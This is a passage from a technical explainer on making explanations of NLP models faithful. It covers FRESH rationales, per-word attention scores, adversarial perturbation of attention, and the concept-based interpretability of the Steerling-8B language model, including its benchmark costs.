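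Keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so Lei and colleagues had to train the selector by sampling, much as Xu and colleagues did with hard attention. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes how hard it is to train the selector and predictor together when the only feedback is whether the final label is right. If the selector keeps the wrong words, the predictor learns little from them, and a poor predictor gives the selector little useful feedback.

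Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, who came from both sides of the 2019 dispute, avoided this problem in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. Their method, FRESH, trains the parts separately. An ordinary classifier first learns the task from full texts. Any scoring method, such as attention or gradients, can then rank the words by their importance to that classifier. The highest-scoring words become the rationales, and a second classifier learns to predict the label from these alone.

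The rationale is faithful by construction because the predictor receives no other text. Suppose the selector keeps only "loved" from the review "the acting was awful but I loved it", and the predictor answers "positive". The word "awful" cannot have affected the predictor's calculation.

This guarantee is useful but narrow. It doesn't explain why the selector, which received both words as input, kept "loved" and dropped "awful". FRESH's designers point out that the scores it uses to choose words need not be faithful themselves. If those scores come from attention, all the earlier doubts about attention weights apply to the selection.

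The selection can also encode the answer. Like the attention weights in the earlier punctuation example, a selector could pick out a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. The rationale would be faithful to what the predictor read, but the selector would have made the decision. Joint training could reward such a code directly. FRESH removes that reward because it doesn't adjust the selector to help the predictor, but the selector's scores still come from a classifier that has read the whole text.

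FRESH also explains only its second classifier, which was trained on shortened texts and may work differently from the first. When a rationale contains several words, it doesn't show how the predictor combined them.

These models can lose little accuracy. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), a FRESH classifier scored an F1 of 97.1 on Yelp reviews with words selected by a method called DeepLift, compared with 96.9 for the full text. Selecting words by attention weights multiplied by their gradients worked about as well, but results varied with the method used to score the words. Yelp reviews often express the same opinion more than once, so a task that requires details from the whole text would be a harder test.

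### Giving each word its own score

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, kept all the words but added a second number to the weighted sum:

c = α₁s₁h₁ + α₂s₂h₂ + …

The attention weight α depends on the context, while s is the same wherever a word occurs. In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each word in its vocabulary and multiplies it by the sum of the components of the word's embedding to get s. Another version, inspired by RETAIN, learns a separate number for each component. If "film" has α = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the network multiplies its vector by 0.05 before adding it to the others. If "great" has α = 0.3 and s = 2, the factor is 0.6.

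They tested three versions with five kinds of encoder, including BERT, on five sets of texts. F1 usually stayed within a few hundredths of the original, but it fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on SST in one version with BERT. To test the explanations, they deleted the highest-ranked word and counted how often the decision changed. The table gives the average percentage of decisions that changed for the simplest version, and a higher percentage is better. The rankings are those Serrano and Smith used.

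| Ranking | Additive attention, original | With word scores | Dot-product attention, original | With word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Gradient for the weight | 8.2 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7 | 14.0 | 8.2 | 11.8 |

In all three versions, the word scores improved both gradient-based rankings but made the plain attention weights a worse guide. Chrysostomou and Aletras report an improvement in 12 of 18 comparisons, and the other six are the ones that use the weights alone.

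This is because the formula now multiplies each vector by αs, so a map of α leaves out s. The gradient for a weight includes s and can also be negative. The method is therefore a reasonable way to improve explanations that combine attention with gradients, but anyone who displays the ordinary heat map would be better off without the method. Even the best ranking changed only 14% of decisions, probably in part because many of the texts contain redundant evidence.

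### Training against disturbed weights

In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) changed the training instead of the formula. Using adversarial training, they disturbed the attention scores while the network learned and taught it to answer correctly anyway. Jain and Wallace, by contrast, had searched for misleading weights in a network that was already trained.

At each training step, the program computes the gradient g of the error with respect to the scores before softmax. It then adds the disturbance

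r = ε × g / (length of g)

to the scores, where ε is a small number that sets the size of the disturbance. This is approximately the most harmful change of that size.

In the first worked example, the scores were 2, 0 and 1 and the output was +0.58. If the correct decision is positive and ε is 1, the disturbance lowers the first score to 1.18 and raises the others to 0.41 and 1.41. The weights change from 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to 0.37, 0.17 and 0.46, and the output falls to +0.20. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the disturbed version. A second variant builds the disturbance from the differences between the words' scores, which is meant to make the network distinguish more sharply between the words.

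Kitada and Iyatomi used recurrent networks like Jain and Wallace's on ten data sets for classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They report that the second variant performed best on nine of the ten, and that its weights correlated more strongly with gradient-based importance on all ten.

A network can resist disturbance without its weights becoming a better explanation. It can widen the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant words, which would improve the attention map. But it can also make its encoded inputs more alike, so that it matters less which of them gets the weight. Mohankumar and colleagues tried to prevent that kind of similarity. The higher correlation with gradients suggests that adversarial training did more than make the weights irrelevant, though removing the highlighted words would test this more directly.

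### Two conditions for a faithful explanation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs with explanations built in. The paper defines a faithful explanation by two conditions, agreement and validity.

Agreement means that the scores predict, to within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. If a word's score is 0.8, replacing the word with a blank should lower the model's score for its answer by about 0.8. Validity means that the model's training included interventions of this kind. Otherwise the test may measure how the model reacts to an unfamiliar input instead of what the word contributed.

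Many of the earlier experiments fall short of validity, including Kim and Canny's black patches and Basu and Chakraborty's deleted or replaced words.

Steerling-8B is trained to predict the original tokens after a random share of them is replaced with a mask token. Because its training inputs contain masked words, masking a word is a valid way to test that word's importance.

However, Madsen and colleagues score input words with integrated gradients rather than attention weights, using the mask token as the blank input. Only the two ends of the path from the mask token's vector to the real word's vector are ordinary inputs, although they describe the whole path as states the model was trained on. The points between are blends of the two vectors, so the method only partly satisfies the validity condition. None of the four interpretability measures they track during training checks how well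 the word scores predict the effect of masking.

### Contributions from concepts

Steerling-8B can also divide its output among concepts. Before the output layer, it writes its internal vector as a sum of three parts:

known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 labelled topics and styles, which an automated system used to annotate the training text. The model learns the unknown concepts, about three times as many, without labels. Each concept has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1. A concept's contribution to an output word's score is its activation multiplied by the match between its vector and that word. If "cooking" has an activation of 0.9 and a match of 2 with "oven", it contributes 1.8 to the score for "oven". Setting the activation to zero would lower that score by exactly 1.8, as long as the other parts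 stay the same.

This is the arithmetic of RETAIN with concepts in place of medical codes, and it has the same limit. The contributions don't explain how the layers of ordinary attention compute the activations. The Concept-Wrapper Network for driving also left unexplained how the concepts are computed from the scene. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee does not extend to every neuron or attention head.

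The sum is also exact however good or bad the concepts are, because the remainder is defined as everything the other two parts leave out. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the model to rely less on the remainder and measured its share. After the main training and a further 150 billion tokens, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. But this figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output a person could read from the labels. A language model rated how well the known concepts' labels matched the words those concepts most strongly promoted, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

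Madsen and colleagues showed why validity matters with an experiment on steering, in which they added a concept's vector inside the model to make the generated text express that concept. The main training had never included this intervention, and after that training, steering had no effect at any strength for about a third of the less common concepts. Another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2, giving it 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Text produced by asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for expressing the concept and 1.59 for quality.

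They then added short steering phases to the training, in which the model practised responding to such additions. After the further training, the ratings rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. In a separate comparison of training with and without these phases, they raised the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24 but the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14, which suggests that they contributed to the gains.

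### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with older open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores, in percent, on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
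| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version is about 11% below the average of the other models, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. The instruction-trained version is about 26% below the average of its peers, though they call it competitive for the computation it used. These gaps don't measure the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in data, training methods and amount of computation.

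Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation. However, the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the small models are an uncertain guide to its effect at full size. The curve fitted to them predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, somewhat lower than the actual 2.72. Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model trained without the module would measure the effect directly.
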